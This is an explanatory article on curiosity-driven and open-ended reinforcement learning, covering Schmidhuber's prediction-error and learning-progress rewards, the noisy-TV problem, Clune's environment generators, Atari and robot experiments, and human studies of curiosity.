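# Curiosity-driven agents and self-generated challenges: Schmidhuber, Clune and open-ended learning

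## Agents that choose what to learn

A curiosity-driven agent is a computer program that is rewarded for learning about its surroundings, either instead of or in addition to being rewarded for reaching goals that people set. Research on such agents goes back to 1990, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural network that was rewarded for causing events that a second network failed to predict. In 2011 Schmidhuber proposed that a program should also invent the problems it trains on. Starting in 2019, Jeff Clune, Kenneth Stanley and their colleagues took another approach, building programs that generate new training environments along with the agents that learn to cope with them. Both approaches are part of the study of open-ended learning, which aims to create processes that keep producing new and learnable things with no fixed end point.

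### Learning from reward

All of these systems build on reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. If a robot is learning to get out of a maze, for example, the robot is the agent and the maze is its environment. At every step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image of the corridor ahead, and picks an action, such as turning left or right. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed so far. It receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit and 0 everywhere else. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

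The robot sees only what lies in front of it. As the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, an image of a door may match many places in a maze, so a good policy usually needs some memory of what came before. Designers tend to give less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen, which favors the shorter route.

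Now suppose the way out passes ten junctions with two corridors each, and a single wrong turn ends the attempt. A robot that turns at random gets out about once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) attempts. With twenty junctions, it gets out about once in a million. Every failed attempt earns a reward of 0, so an algorithm that learns by making rewarded actions more likely has nothing to reinforce until the robot gets out. Researchers call such rewards sparse.

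The same arithmetic governs the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model attempts one task G times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the average of the group. If all G attempts fail, or all succeed, every comparison comes out at zero and the model does not change. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

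s(p; G) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With groups of eight, a task that the model solves half the time gives a mixed group in 99% of cases. That falls to 0.8% at the maze's odds of 1 in 1,024, and to about 8% for a task that the model solves 99 times in 100. Training therefore stalls both on tasks far beyond the model and on tasks it has already mastered.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the tasks were too hard for the model. A model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) had to repair bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software projects. The engineers had already fixed the instabilities that had been ruining the run. Even so, average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, only around 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs.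 Each attempt also involved about ten commands, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them mattered.

*RLVP* (2026) gets around this by adding small rewards and penalties along the way, such as a bonus when the model runs the tests and a penalty when it issues a destructive command, so that eight failed attempts no longer all get the same score. Xia and colleagues also address the problem by training a second model to write hints for tasks the first cannot solve, and get better results than the standard method. But both methods need someone who already knows the task, because a person must decide which intermediate steps deserve a bonus, and the hint-writing model works from a reference solution.

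### Running out of tasks

A large collection of human-written tasks, from easy to hard, gets around the problem only until the solver, the model in training, runs out of tasks within its reach. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) measured how fast that happens, counting a task as effective if a model sometimes solved it and sometimes failed. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had trained for more than 20,000 hours of processor time, only about a quarter of its 136,000 training tasks were still effective. The model solved the rest either every time or never.

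Stronger models seem to exhaust the supply of useful tasks sooner. One training recipe kept improving a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over two thousand steps, whereas a more capable model with 4 billion parameters leveled off or got worse after about 300. Lu and colleagues then had OpenAI's language model GPT-5 turn internet text into more than 700,000 new multiple-choice tasks by removing steps of reasoning and adding wrong alternatives. With these tasks added, the stalled model gained an average of 2.27 percentage points across 15 benchmarks, whereas further training on the old tasks had lowered its average by 0.79 points. The new collection is also finite, and a better model will eventually exhaust it too.

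The obvious next step is to generate more tasks automatically, but quantity alone is not enough. Gandhi (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, calls environments the bottleneck for self-improving agents and describes a pipeline that produced 3,255 command-line tasks without human annotation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them improved from 10.7% to 53.3% on Gandhi's own held-out tasks, and from 2.2% to 3.4% on TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark assembled by people. The much smaller gain on TerminalBench raises the question of which tasks are worth generating. The position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) refers to this difficulty by an older nickname, the "problem problem", and suggests continually adjusting tasks to the agent's ability so that they stay challenging yet learnable. *SCALER* (2026) applies that idea to reasoning tasks, retiring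 environments that have become trivial or show no sign of becoming learnable.

### Curricula and evolutionary search

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks in which the early ones teach skills that the later ones need. In the maze, a trainer could put the robot one junction from the exit, where a random turn succeeds half the time, and move it back one junction whenever it has learned the way. The robot's chance of finding the exit would then never fall below one in two, instead of being one in 1,024. But the trainer has to know where the exit is. Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) add in *POET* that for most hard tasks nobody knows the right order in advance, and that the best order can put a harder task before an easier one, because practising it improves performance on the easier one.

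Evolutionary search finds good solutions by imitating natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidates, makes slightly altered copies of them, and retains the copies that score well. Because the method requires only a score for each candidate, not an explanation of why it scores well, researchers can apply it to environments as readily as to the agents inside them.

### Controller, world model and two kinds of reward

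To address sparse reward, Schmidhuber divides the agent into a controller and a world model. The controller chooses the actions and tries to maximize reward. (Control engineers use "controller" for the whole agent.) The world model predicts what the agent will observe next, or compresses the record of what it has observed so far. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022), a later paper in this tradition, labels them C and M. Many reinforcement learning systems have no world model, but a curious agent of Schmidhuber's type needs one because its reward depends on it.

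That reward can be external or intrinsic. The environment or a person gives external reward based on a set goal, such as a positive number for reaching the exit of a maze and a negative one for bumping into a wall. The agent computes intrinsic reward for itself from what it predicts or learns. In Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), the total reward at each moment is a function of the two, such as their sum, and a purely curious agent is one whose external reward is always zero. The two kinds differ in what the reward depends on, not where it is calculated, so a robot that checks for itself whether it has reached the exit is still earning external reward.

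The robot in the maze can now learn from attempts that never reach the exit. Each new corridor gives its world model something to predict, and the controller receives reward for going where there is more to learn. Schmidhuber illustrates this with a world in which every red box holds a new, easily learned geometric pattern and every blue box holds pure noise. The world model improves when the agent opens a red box but not when it opens a blue one, so a controller rewarded for those improvements only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. The reward has to be for improvement, because reward for surprise alone would favor the blue boxes.

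This also makes the controller's job harder, because the reward for a pattern disappears once the world model has learned it, whereas the reward for reaching the exit of a maze stays the same. Standard reinforcement learning methods are not guaranteed to handle such changing rewards well. Schmidhuber reports that intrinsic reward could still speed up the learning of external goals considerably in experiments from 1991 to 2002.

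### Two lines of research

Research in the first line largely tried different measures as the intrinsic reward. In 1990 the reward was the world model's prediction error, the gap between what the model predicted and what happened. The controller sought out situations that produced errors while the world model learned to remove them. The design's central assumption was that the model would improve wherever its error was large, which Schmidhuber later called optimistic. Noise keeps producing errors however long the model trains, a weakness now known as the noisy-TV problem. In 1991 he therefore changed the reward to learning progress, the improvement in the predictions. In a 1995 version, the reward measured how far each new observation shifted the model's probabilities. Between 1997 and 2002 he tested two learning programs that bet against each other on the outcomes of their own experiments.

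A general theory came more than a decade after the working systems. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, describes babies and scientists as losing interest both in what they can already predict and in what stays unpredictable despite some effort, and proposes robots that do the same. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) equates interestingness with "the steepness of the learning curve", measured by compression progress, the number of bits saved when an improved model encodes the same history as the old one. In the work up to the 2010 overview, the agent chose what to observe and do, but its underlying job was always to predict or compress better. In Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011), the program invents explicit tasks, each with its own test of success, and looks for the simplest one it cannot yet solve.

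In Clune's line of work, the challenges first came from outside the agent. In January 2019, Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs presented POET, which uses evolutionary search to generate obstacle courses while simulated walkers learn to cross them. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) made this work part of a larger program to build algorithms that would produce general AI by learning network architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating effective environments. Clune judged generating environments the least studied of the three and probably the hardest. He thought the program could work because biological evolution, a simple process, has already produced general intelligence once, although it took an enormous amount of computation.

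Early environment generators could vary only what their designers had made variable, such as the size and type of an obstacle. Language models loosened that restriction. *OMNI* (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a list of what an agent could and could not yet do, and prompted it to propose the next task and write code to check whether the agent had completed it. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), Faldor, Cully and colleagues, with Clune as a senior author, had language models write the code for the simulated world as well. Such code can in principle describe any environment a computer can simulate, but the experiments ran in one physics simulator, with a robot that had six possible actions.

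Clune's and Schmidhuber's lines of work differ in which part of the system chooses what to learn. In Clune's, the environment generator chooses, and the agent maximizes ordinary external reward. Schmidhuber's systems before 2011 leave the environment unchanged and let the controller choose. Language models have brought the two approaches closer together, because one model can both write tasks and try to solve them. Schmidhuber is not convinced that present systems should be called curious. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), a position paper he co-authored, distinguishes finding answers to given questions from coming up with good questions, and argues that work on language-model agents concentrates on the former. Such an agent may try many actions, but its weights stay fixed throughout, so in the paper's view it samples without learning. The paper leaves open whether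 a model's processing of a growing conversation could partly substitute for updating its weights.

### Where does such an agent end up?

People who set an agent's goals can at least say what success would look like. It is much less clear where learning leads when the agent chooses what to learn, and the literature contains several possible answers.

An agent that chooses what to learn may find a source of randomness and stay with it. It may also pursue endless trivial variations, all new and all learnable, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, an example from Faldor and colleagues. Learning may also stop, because intrinsic reward disappears once the world model predicts everything within the agent's reach. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of this risk, in which the models that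 write, solve and grade tasks adapt to one another while results on independent tests stagnate or decline. The hopeful outcome is growing competence. Schmidhuber's model for this in 2011 was the infant, whose skills from play later help with problems that other people set. An agent could also go through more than one of these outcomes, improving for a long time and then stalling.

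## Rewarding surprise and novelty

In Schmidhuber's 1990 design, the simplest form of artificial curiosity, the controller's reward is the world model's prediction error. The world model M takes the latest observation x_t and the controller's action a_t, and predicts the next observation. Measured as a squared distance, the intrinsic reward is

r_t = ‖M(x_t, a_t) − x_{t+1}‖².

As the world model learns, the reward for familiar events shrinks and the controller gets "bored" with them (Schmidhuber, 1991, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*). In the 1990 version, the controller and world model were both recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier steps. The world model had an extra output that learned to predict its own error, and the controller learned to choose actions that raised this output.

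Without external reward, the two networks play a minimax game over E(C, M), the expected error when controller C chooses the actions and model M makes the predictions. Training changes M to lower E and C to raise it. If the world is deterministic and M can learn it completely, M can reduce E to zero whatever C does, and the intrinsic reward disappears. If part of the world is random, M cannot reduce its error there below a certain minimum, and C does best by going wherever that minimum is highest. External reward complicates the game because the controller can then gain reward without increasing the model's error.

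In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), Schmidhuber argues that generative adversarial networks, a method introduced in 2014 for generating realistic images, are a case of this game. In his account, the controller outputs an image and the world model predicts whether it belongs to a given training set. The 2014 paper had distinguished its method from predictability minimization, another of Schmidhuber's methods, on the grounds that predictability minimization was not a minimax game. Schmidhuber disputes that claim.

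### A coin and a lamp

Suppose a robot can watch one of two things. A screen shows the result of a new coin toss at every step, 0 for tails and 1 for heads. Next to it is a lamp that the robot can turn on with a switch. If the world model predicts the value p for the coin, its expected squared error is

½p² + ½(1 − p)² = ¼ + (p − ½)².

The best prediction is ½, and even that leaves an error of 0.25 at every step, forever.

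Suppose the world model at first expects the lamp to stay dark (0) when the robot turns the switch on, and each observation of the lit lamp (1) halves the prediction error. The squared errors are then 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on. The lamp gives more reward than the coin at the first step, the same at the second, and less from then on. Over a thousand steps, the lamp gives a total reward of about 1.33 and the coin about 250. A robot that maximizes this reward may try the switch, but it ends up watching the coin.

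The coin is a simple case of the noisy TV problem. Schmidhuber points out that a predictor's own limits have the same effect, even without true randomness. A short program can generate the digits of π, but a simple statistical predictor does no better than guessing at them, so an agent rewarded for such a predictor's errors could watch the digits indefinitely.

Rewarding error also gets the effect of noise backwards. If a gauge fluctuates randomly with variance s, the smallest achievable squared error is s, so a noisier gauge earns a larger reward. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among options of uncertain value, and proves that the optimal bonus for exploring an option never rises with the noise in its observations. The proof uses the fact that an agent can add noise to clean observations, and so copy anything an agent with noisier observations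 does, but cannot remove noise from noisy ones.

### Surprise is not novelty

Surprise depends on what the world model predicted, whereas novelty depends on what the agent has met before. A common way to reward novelty is with a bonus based on visit counts. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions two versions, 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state. With the second, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so researchers use pseudo-counts for them. A model estimates how probable each image is, and the change in that estimate after the image appears is used to calculate an effective count, which can be above zero for a new image that resembles old ones.

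Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008 and which later contributed to POET, rewards novelty in evolutionary search. It scores each candidate by how far its behavior lies from the most similar behaviors in an archive of earlier ones. The researcher decides which features define a behavior, such as where a robot comes to rest in a maze. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) write in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that work in this field has often found much more interesting solutions than a search that scores candidates only by how well they achieve a goal.

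The coin remains surprising after it stops being novel. After a thousand tosses, the robot has seen each side about 500 times, so the count-based bonus has fallen to about 0.045, but the squared error is still 0.25. In a corridor of doors numbered from 1 to 1,000, the world model soon predicts the next number without error, even though every door is a place the robot has never been. A behavior can also be novel when none of its states are. For example, a robot that walks through familiar rooms in a new order visits no new state, but it adds a new behavior to an archive of routes.

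However, counting does not protect an agent from noise in general. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that a screen of white noise shows a new image every time, so the bonus for new states never runs out. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that this can happen with only four possible observations. Their example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colors according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

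Inspecting is a better way to learn than playing. An agent that inspects loses nothing by missing the display, because it could produce equivalent output by tossing a few coins. An agent that plays and has heard nothing so far still cannot tell a late alarm from no alarm. Yet over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the count-based bonus chooses play. After inspecting, the agent sees almost nothing but the label 0, which earns a smaller bonus each time, while the display keeps producing other labels as well. Rewarding surprise also leads the agent to choose play, whatever the discount factor. The proof covers the optimal policies for each reward, so better learning algorithms would not change this.

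### Tests in mazes and video games

Around 2017, researchers began to try these rewards on agents that learn from images. Predicting every pixel is difficult and mostly pointless. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves in a breeze, whose exact positions no model can predict and which make no difference to the agent. Their system therefore predicts a summary of the next image. To learn which details belong in the summary, a network called an inverse model takes the summaries of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the summary to include them. A second network, the forward model, predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. The intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error multiplied by a constant.

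Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze based on the video game Doom, where the only external reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away by the best route, a standard learning algorithm never found the vest. With the curiosity reward added, it succeeded every time, while an earlier method that rewarded information gain averaged 46.1%. From 350 steps away, the curious agent learned the task in two of three runs, and an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never did. They also replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step task. The curious agent still got a perfect score, while the pixel-predicting one did much worse. This is good evidence that the curiosity reward avoids the leaves problem, but the agent had no influence over the noise, and an inverse model filters out exactly that kind.

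The same agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any external reward. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying kept it in parts of the game it already knew. It did not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Crossing the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more training there, with curiosity as its only reward, it averaged 97.5 and left most of the level unseen. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned what came before it, so the reward fell to almost nothing and the agent's skills decayed.

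In August 2018, Burda and colleagues reported a much larger test of the same type of reward, covering 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no external reward and no signal that a game had ended. The researchers used game scores only to evaluate the agents. Agents using summaries from an inverse model outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those using summaries from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. In two-player Pong, with curiosity controlling both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the software running the game.

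These results depend partly on the games. In Breakout, for example, each brick the player hits makes the pattern of remaining bricks less familiar, and losing brings back the standard wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty tends to earn points because game designers arrange their games that way. Where that connection is weak, as in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent can do worse than a random one.

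Burda and colleagues had not seen agents get stuck on noise in these games, so they built a noisy TV. They used a nine-room maze in which the agent received an external reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. The agent never got there without curiosity, but usually learned to get there every time when curiosity was added. They then put in a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. The inverse model could not be expected to filter out this noise, because a new channel is good evidence that the agent has just taken that action. A purely curious agent would also lack the external reward that gave this one a reason to leave the television.

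Two months later, the trap appeared in an ordinary game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* compared two curious agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The agent rewarded for errors in predicting what would happen next averaged 400 points and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game randomly repeat the previous action to stop agents from memorizing a fixed series of moves. An agent standing at the boundary between the rooms could therefore never predict which side it would be on next.

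The other agent used the new method, random network distillation (RND), in which the prediction target has no random element. A network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network trains to reproduce that list. The intrinsic reward is the second network's squared error, which measures novelty because it stays high for images unlike those the network has trained on. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without an exploration bonus. With no external reward, RND still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level.

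Once the RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stayed rare in its experience because they are hard to reach. The agent also rarely finished the level, which has six doors and four keys that each work once. To get through the last two doors, it had to leave two easier ones shut, and the novelty bonus gave it too little reason to save the keys.

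### Work on noise since 2025

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe exploration in noisy environments as an open problem. They compared seven intrinsic rewards in MountainCar, a simple simulation in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and measured the share each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

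| Intrinsic reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction (the method of Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from earlier states in the same attempt | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
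| Prediction error with an inverse model | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The 2017 inverse-model reward fell from nearly the best to the worst when noise was added, as expected when the agent's own action causes the noise. RND lost more than a third of its coverage with noise. Its prediction targets are deterministic, but random observations still give it unfamiliar inputs.

Rewarding disagreement among world models worked better. Models trained separately on the coin all learn to predict a probability of ½ and stop disagreeing, which is why *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes disagreement as an approximation of uncertainty about what is learnable. The drawback is that this method requires training several models.

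The method of Hou and colleagues is a form of learning progress, the remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Its performance fell the least when noise was added, but four of the other methods did better without noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is also uncertain, with results of 67.0% ± 14.6 and 61.0% ± 5.0 over five runs each. Its advantage was clearer in a three-dimensional maze, where it covered the most ground whether the noise came from a wall of flickering pixels or from an action that brought up random pictures.

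How quickly a method learns to ignore noise matters too. In a test with handwritten digits, one transition always led to the same image and another led to a random one. The reward that subtracts an estimate of the noise took about 400 steps to fall to zero for both, and until then it was higher for the random transition. With the method of Hou and colleagues, the reward fell to zero in about 150 steps and was similar for both transitions from the start.

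In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) instead subtract the error they expect to remain once the world model has finished training. For the coin, the reward becomes 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. For the lamp, no error will remain, so the agent is rewarded with the full error until the model has learned the switch. A separate network, the critic, learns to estimate the remaining error from the mistakes the world model still makes just after each update. Bhaskara and Wang expected the critic to learn quickly because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what will happen.

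In their framework, the 1990 reward is the special case in which the estimate is always zero, which is correct only in a fully deterministic world. In a small grid world with both learnable and random parts, their own reward produced a more accurate world model than raw prediction error, visit counts or RND did. They deliberately kept this world simple, so the result does not show how well a critic would work on camera images. The estimate also includes any error that the world model is too limited to remove. An agent with a simple statistical predictor should therefore stop getting reward from the digits of π as well, even though a better predictor could learn them.

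## Rewarding learning progress

Bhaskara and Wang's critic has to estimate how much error will remain when training is over. The remedy that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 avoids that forecast by comparing the world model with a slightly earlier version of itself. Take the model's error on some piece of experience, train the model for a while, and measure its error on the same experience again. The learning progress is the difference:

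LP = e_before − e_after.

Once the world model has learned to predict ½ for the coin, its expected error stays at 0.25 with further training, so the coin gives no reward. The lamp's error falls from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.0625, which is progress of 0.75 and then 0.19, so the reward fades as the model masters the switch. The coin and the mastered lamp both end up giving no reward because the error has stopped changing, even though it is high for the coin and low for the lamp.

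The lamp's rewards add up to 1, which is the error the model started with. The intermediate errors cancel in the sum, so an agent can never get more total reward from one source than its model's initial error on that source. To keep getting reward, it has to move on to something else it can learn.

### Red boxes and blue boxes

In Schmidhuber's example world, red boxes contain learnable patterns and blue boxes contain noise, which helps show how rewarding learning progress steers an agent. The figures below are invented for illustration. The error is the world model's average error per pixel, measured before and after the model trains on what the agent has just seen.

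| Visit | Error before | Error after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First red box | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| First red box again | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Blue box | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Blue box again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second red box | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Suppose each new red box is three steps from the last one. An agent rewarded for prediction error gets 0.25 per step for staring into a blue box and 0.20 per step for walking from one red box to the next, so it keeps watching the noise. If the agent is rewarded for progress instead, staring gives nothing and walking gives about 0.17 per step.

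The agent had never opened the second red box, so it could expect progress there only because red boxes had brought progress in the past. Schmidhuber takes this as evidence that an agent can learn which unvisited places are worth visiting. If all the boxes were gray, the agent would have to open each one to find out whether it brought progress.

Both versions of the model must be tested on the same data. Otherwise, an easy observation after a hard one would look like learning. Memorization could look like learning too, because a model with enough memory could store the contents of a blue box pixel by pixel and then do much better on that box the second time. Schmidhuber's later theory addresses this by counting the size of the model as well as its errors.

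### Two designs from 1991

The 1991 agent consisted of four networks. Besides the world model and the controller, it had a network that estimated the long-term value of each action and a confidence network, which received the same input as the world model and learned to predict how large the world model's error would be. At each step:

1. The controller chooses an action, or occasionally a random one is substituted to keep the agent exploring.
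2. The world model predicts the result, observes what happens and adjusts itself.
3. The confidence network adjusts its estimate of the world model's error.
4. The agent receives the confidence network's old estimate minus its new one, plus any external reward.
5. A standard method called Q-learning uses this reward to update the value of the action.

In the simplest version, the confidence estimate is the share of past predictions that failed. Say the world model always predicts heads and has been wrong in 5 of 10 tosses. If it is wrong again, the estimate rises from 5/10 to 6/11 and the reward is −0.045. If it is right, the estimate falls to 5/11 and the reward is +0.045. With a fair coin, both outcomes are equally likely, so the agent gains nothing on average. If the model instead learns a rule and stops making mistakes, the estimate falls at every step and the reward stays positive.

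Schmidhuber's alternative design replaces the confidence network with a network H, which predicts how training will change the world model's output. For example, a world model might move its prediction a tenth of the way toward each result it sees. If it gives heads a probability of 0.5, that rises to 0.55 after heads and falls to 0.45 after tails. H learns slowly, so its prediction averages these changes and settles near zero. When the model is learning about the lamp, the changes all go in the same direction, so H predicts a clear shift.

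The intrinsic reward is the absolute value of H's prediction. The averaging must come before taking the absolute value, because each toss produces a change of about 0.05 in absolute size, and an agent rewarded by that amount would keep watching the coin.

Schmidhuber reports a test of a confidence-network agent in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The world model's error in predicting the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on states where its predictions could still improve. However, the test compared the agent only with random exploration, which wastes time in the states this agent learns to avoid.

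### Learning the odds

The coin is not completely unlearnable. Nobody can predict the next toss, but an agent can find out whether the coin is fair. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, built an agent whose task was to learn such probabilities. For every combination of state and action, it counts how often each outcome k has followed and uses the observed share, p_k, as its estimate. One way they propose to measure progress is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

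D(t) = Σ_k p_k(t+1) ln [p_k(t+1) / p_k(t)].

Here p_k(t) is the estimate before the observation and p_k(t+1) is the estimate after it. Outcomes whose estimate is zero before or after the observation contribute nothing.

After 5 heads in 10 tosses, the estimate for each side is 1/2. If the next toss is heads, the estimates become 6/11 and 5/11, and the reward is

(6/11) ln(12/11) + (5/11) ln(10/11) ≈ 0.0041.

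After 50 heads in 100 coin tosses, one more head gives a reward of only 0.00005. The reward therefore disappears as the estimates settle, even though each toss remains just as unpredictable.

Two other measures in the paper are the sum of the absolute changes in the estimates and the change in the distribution's entropy, or overall uncertainty. Storck and colleagues state that all the measures shrink in proportion to 1/c, where c is the number of observations. That holds for the absolute changes, which fall from 0.091 to 0.0099 in the coin example, but the divergence falls faster, roughly as 1/c². Both measures limit the coin's attraction for the agent. Over a thousand tosses, the expected total reward is about 6.5 using the sum of absolute changes, compared with 250 using squared prediction error.

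The published tests used the absolute changes and the entropy. In a world of ten states, every action in nine of them had a fixed result, and every action in the tenth sent the agent to a random state. The agent learned to go straight to the tenth state from any of the others. This was the right behavior, despite its resemblance to the noisy-TV problem, because the probabilities of the outcomes in the tenth state were almost all there was to learn.

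The agent took a while to discover this. After 1,024 steps its estimates were much further from the true probabilities than those of random exploration, with a total divergence of about 65 to 68, compared with 3 for random exploration. After 262,144 steps it was ahead, with a divergence of 0.35 compared with 1.07. In a larger world of 100 states, Storck and colleagues measured how long the learned model's entropy took to reach 459.0, just short of the true value of 460.5. The curious agent needed 26 million steps, and random exploration needed 1.6 billion. They also mention experiments that added external goals, where curiosity helped the agent reach them in one environment and slowed it down in another.

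### Why progress is hard to measure

Learning progress is a small difference between two noisy error measurements. Suppose measurements of an error vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, and training has reduced the true error by 0.01. If the agent averages n measurements before training and n after, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2/n). Reducing that to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 measurements before and 800 after, and the world model will usually have changed again by the time the agent has collected them.

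Hou and colleagues show that comparing single versions of a model can make measured progress negative even when the model has gained information, because the earlier version may happen to do well on a particular case. Their solution is similar to the confidence network of 1991. A second network learns the expected error of the previous version of the world model, and the agent subtracts the current error from that estimate. Assuming Gaussian noise, they prove that the resulting reward is at least proportional to the information gained. The earlier error is an average, but the current one still comes from a single observation.

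The method also works in video games. In Space Invaders, Hou and colleagues added idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. Their agent's score fell by 3.9%, while the method that had done best in the normal game lost its entire score.

The reward for learning progress also arrives late, because the system must first train the world model and then test the old and new versions. In Schmidhuber's general scheme this can take many steps. The controller does other things in the meantime, so the learning algorithm must work out which of the controller's past actions led to the progress. The 1991 agents avoided the delay by updating after every step and using only the latest input, which gives a cruder measure of progress.

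The reward also disappears as the agent earns it, though not always steadily. The value of a place may first rise, as the model starts to learn it, and then fall to zero. In Schmidhuber's small 1991 environment, continually updating the values from recent experience was enough, at a learning rate he describes as a heuristic choice.

Finally, a network can get worse at an old skill while it practices a new one. Its progress on the old skill is then negative, which discourages the agent from practicing that skill again when it should. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, therefore propose rewarding the size of the change in either direction. But an agent could then gain reward by forgetting things and relearning them. If an error goes from 1 to 0, back to 1 and again to 0, the signed progress adds up to 1 but the absolute progress adds up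 to 3.

### Robots and people

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan applied learning progress to physical robots. In an experiment they published with Verena Hafner in 2007, a Sony robot dog lay on an infant's play mat among toys that it could bite or hit. Their program split the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and tracked the average prediction error in each. The robot then favored actions in regions where the error was falling fastest. Averaging over a region smooths out the noise in single measurements if the situations in it are alike. The robot started with undirected movements and then concentrated on one kind of activity after another, in an order its designers had not programmed, until it was biting the toys that could be bitten and hitting those that responded to hitting.

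Psychologists have since tested whether people choose in a similar way. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let participants choose freely among several learning activities, and tested whether their percentage of correct answers and their learning progress guided these choices. Participants used their percentage of correct answers to avoid activities that were too easy, but the models that best fitted their choices also included learning progress.

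In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues separately studied how people decide when to leave an environment and where to go next. Participants explored environments with predictable but noisy sequences of events. They stayed longer when they were making more learning progress, and chose the next environment partly by how much progress they expected there and partly by how new it looked.

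Children also seem to seek learning progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 102 four-year-olds, mostly white, middle-class and Dutch, guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and they tended to pick ones that were newer and offered more learning progress. Those with a stronger interest in progress also learned better, but this correlation does not show that seeking progress caused the better learning.

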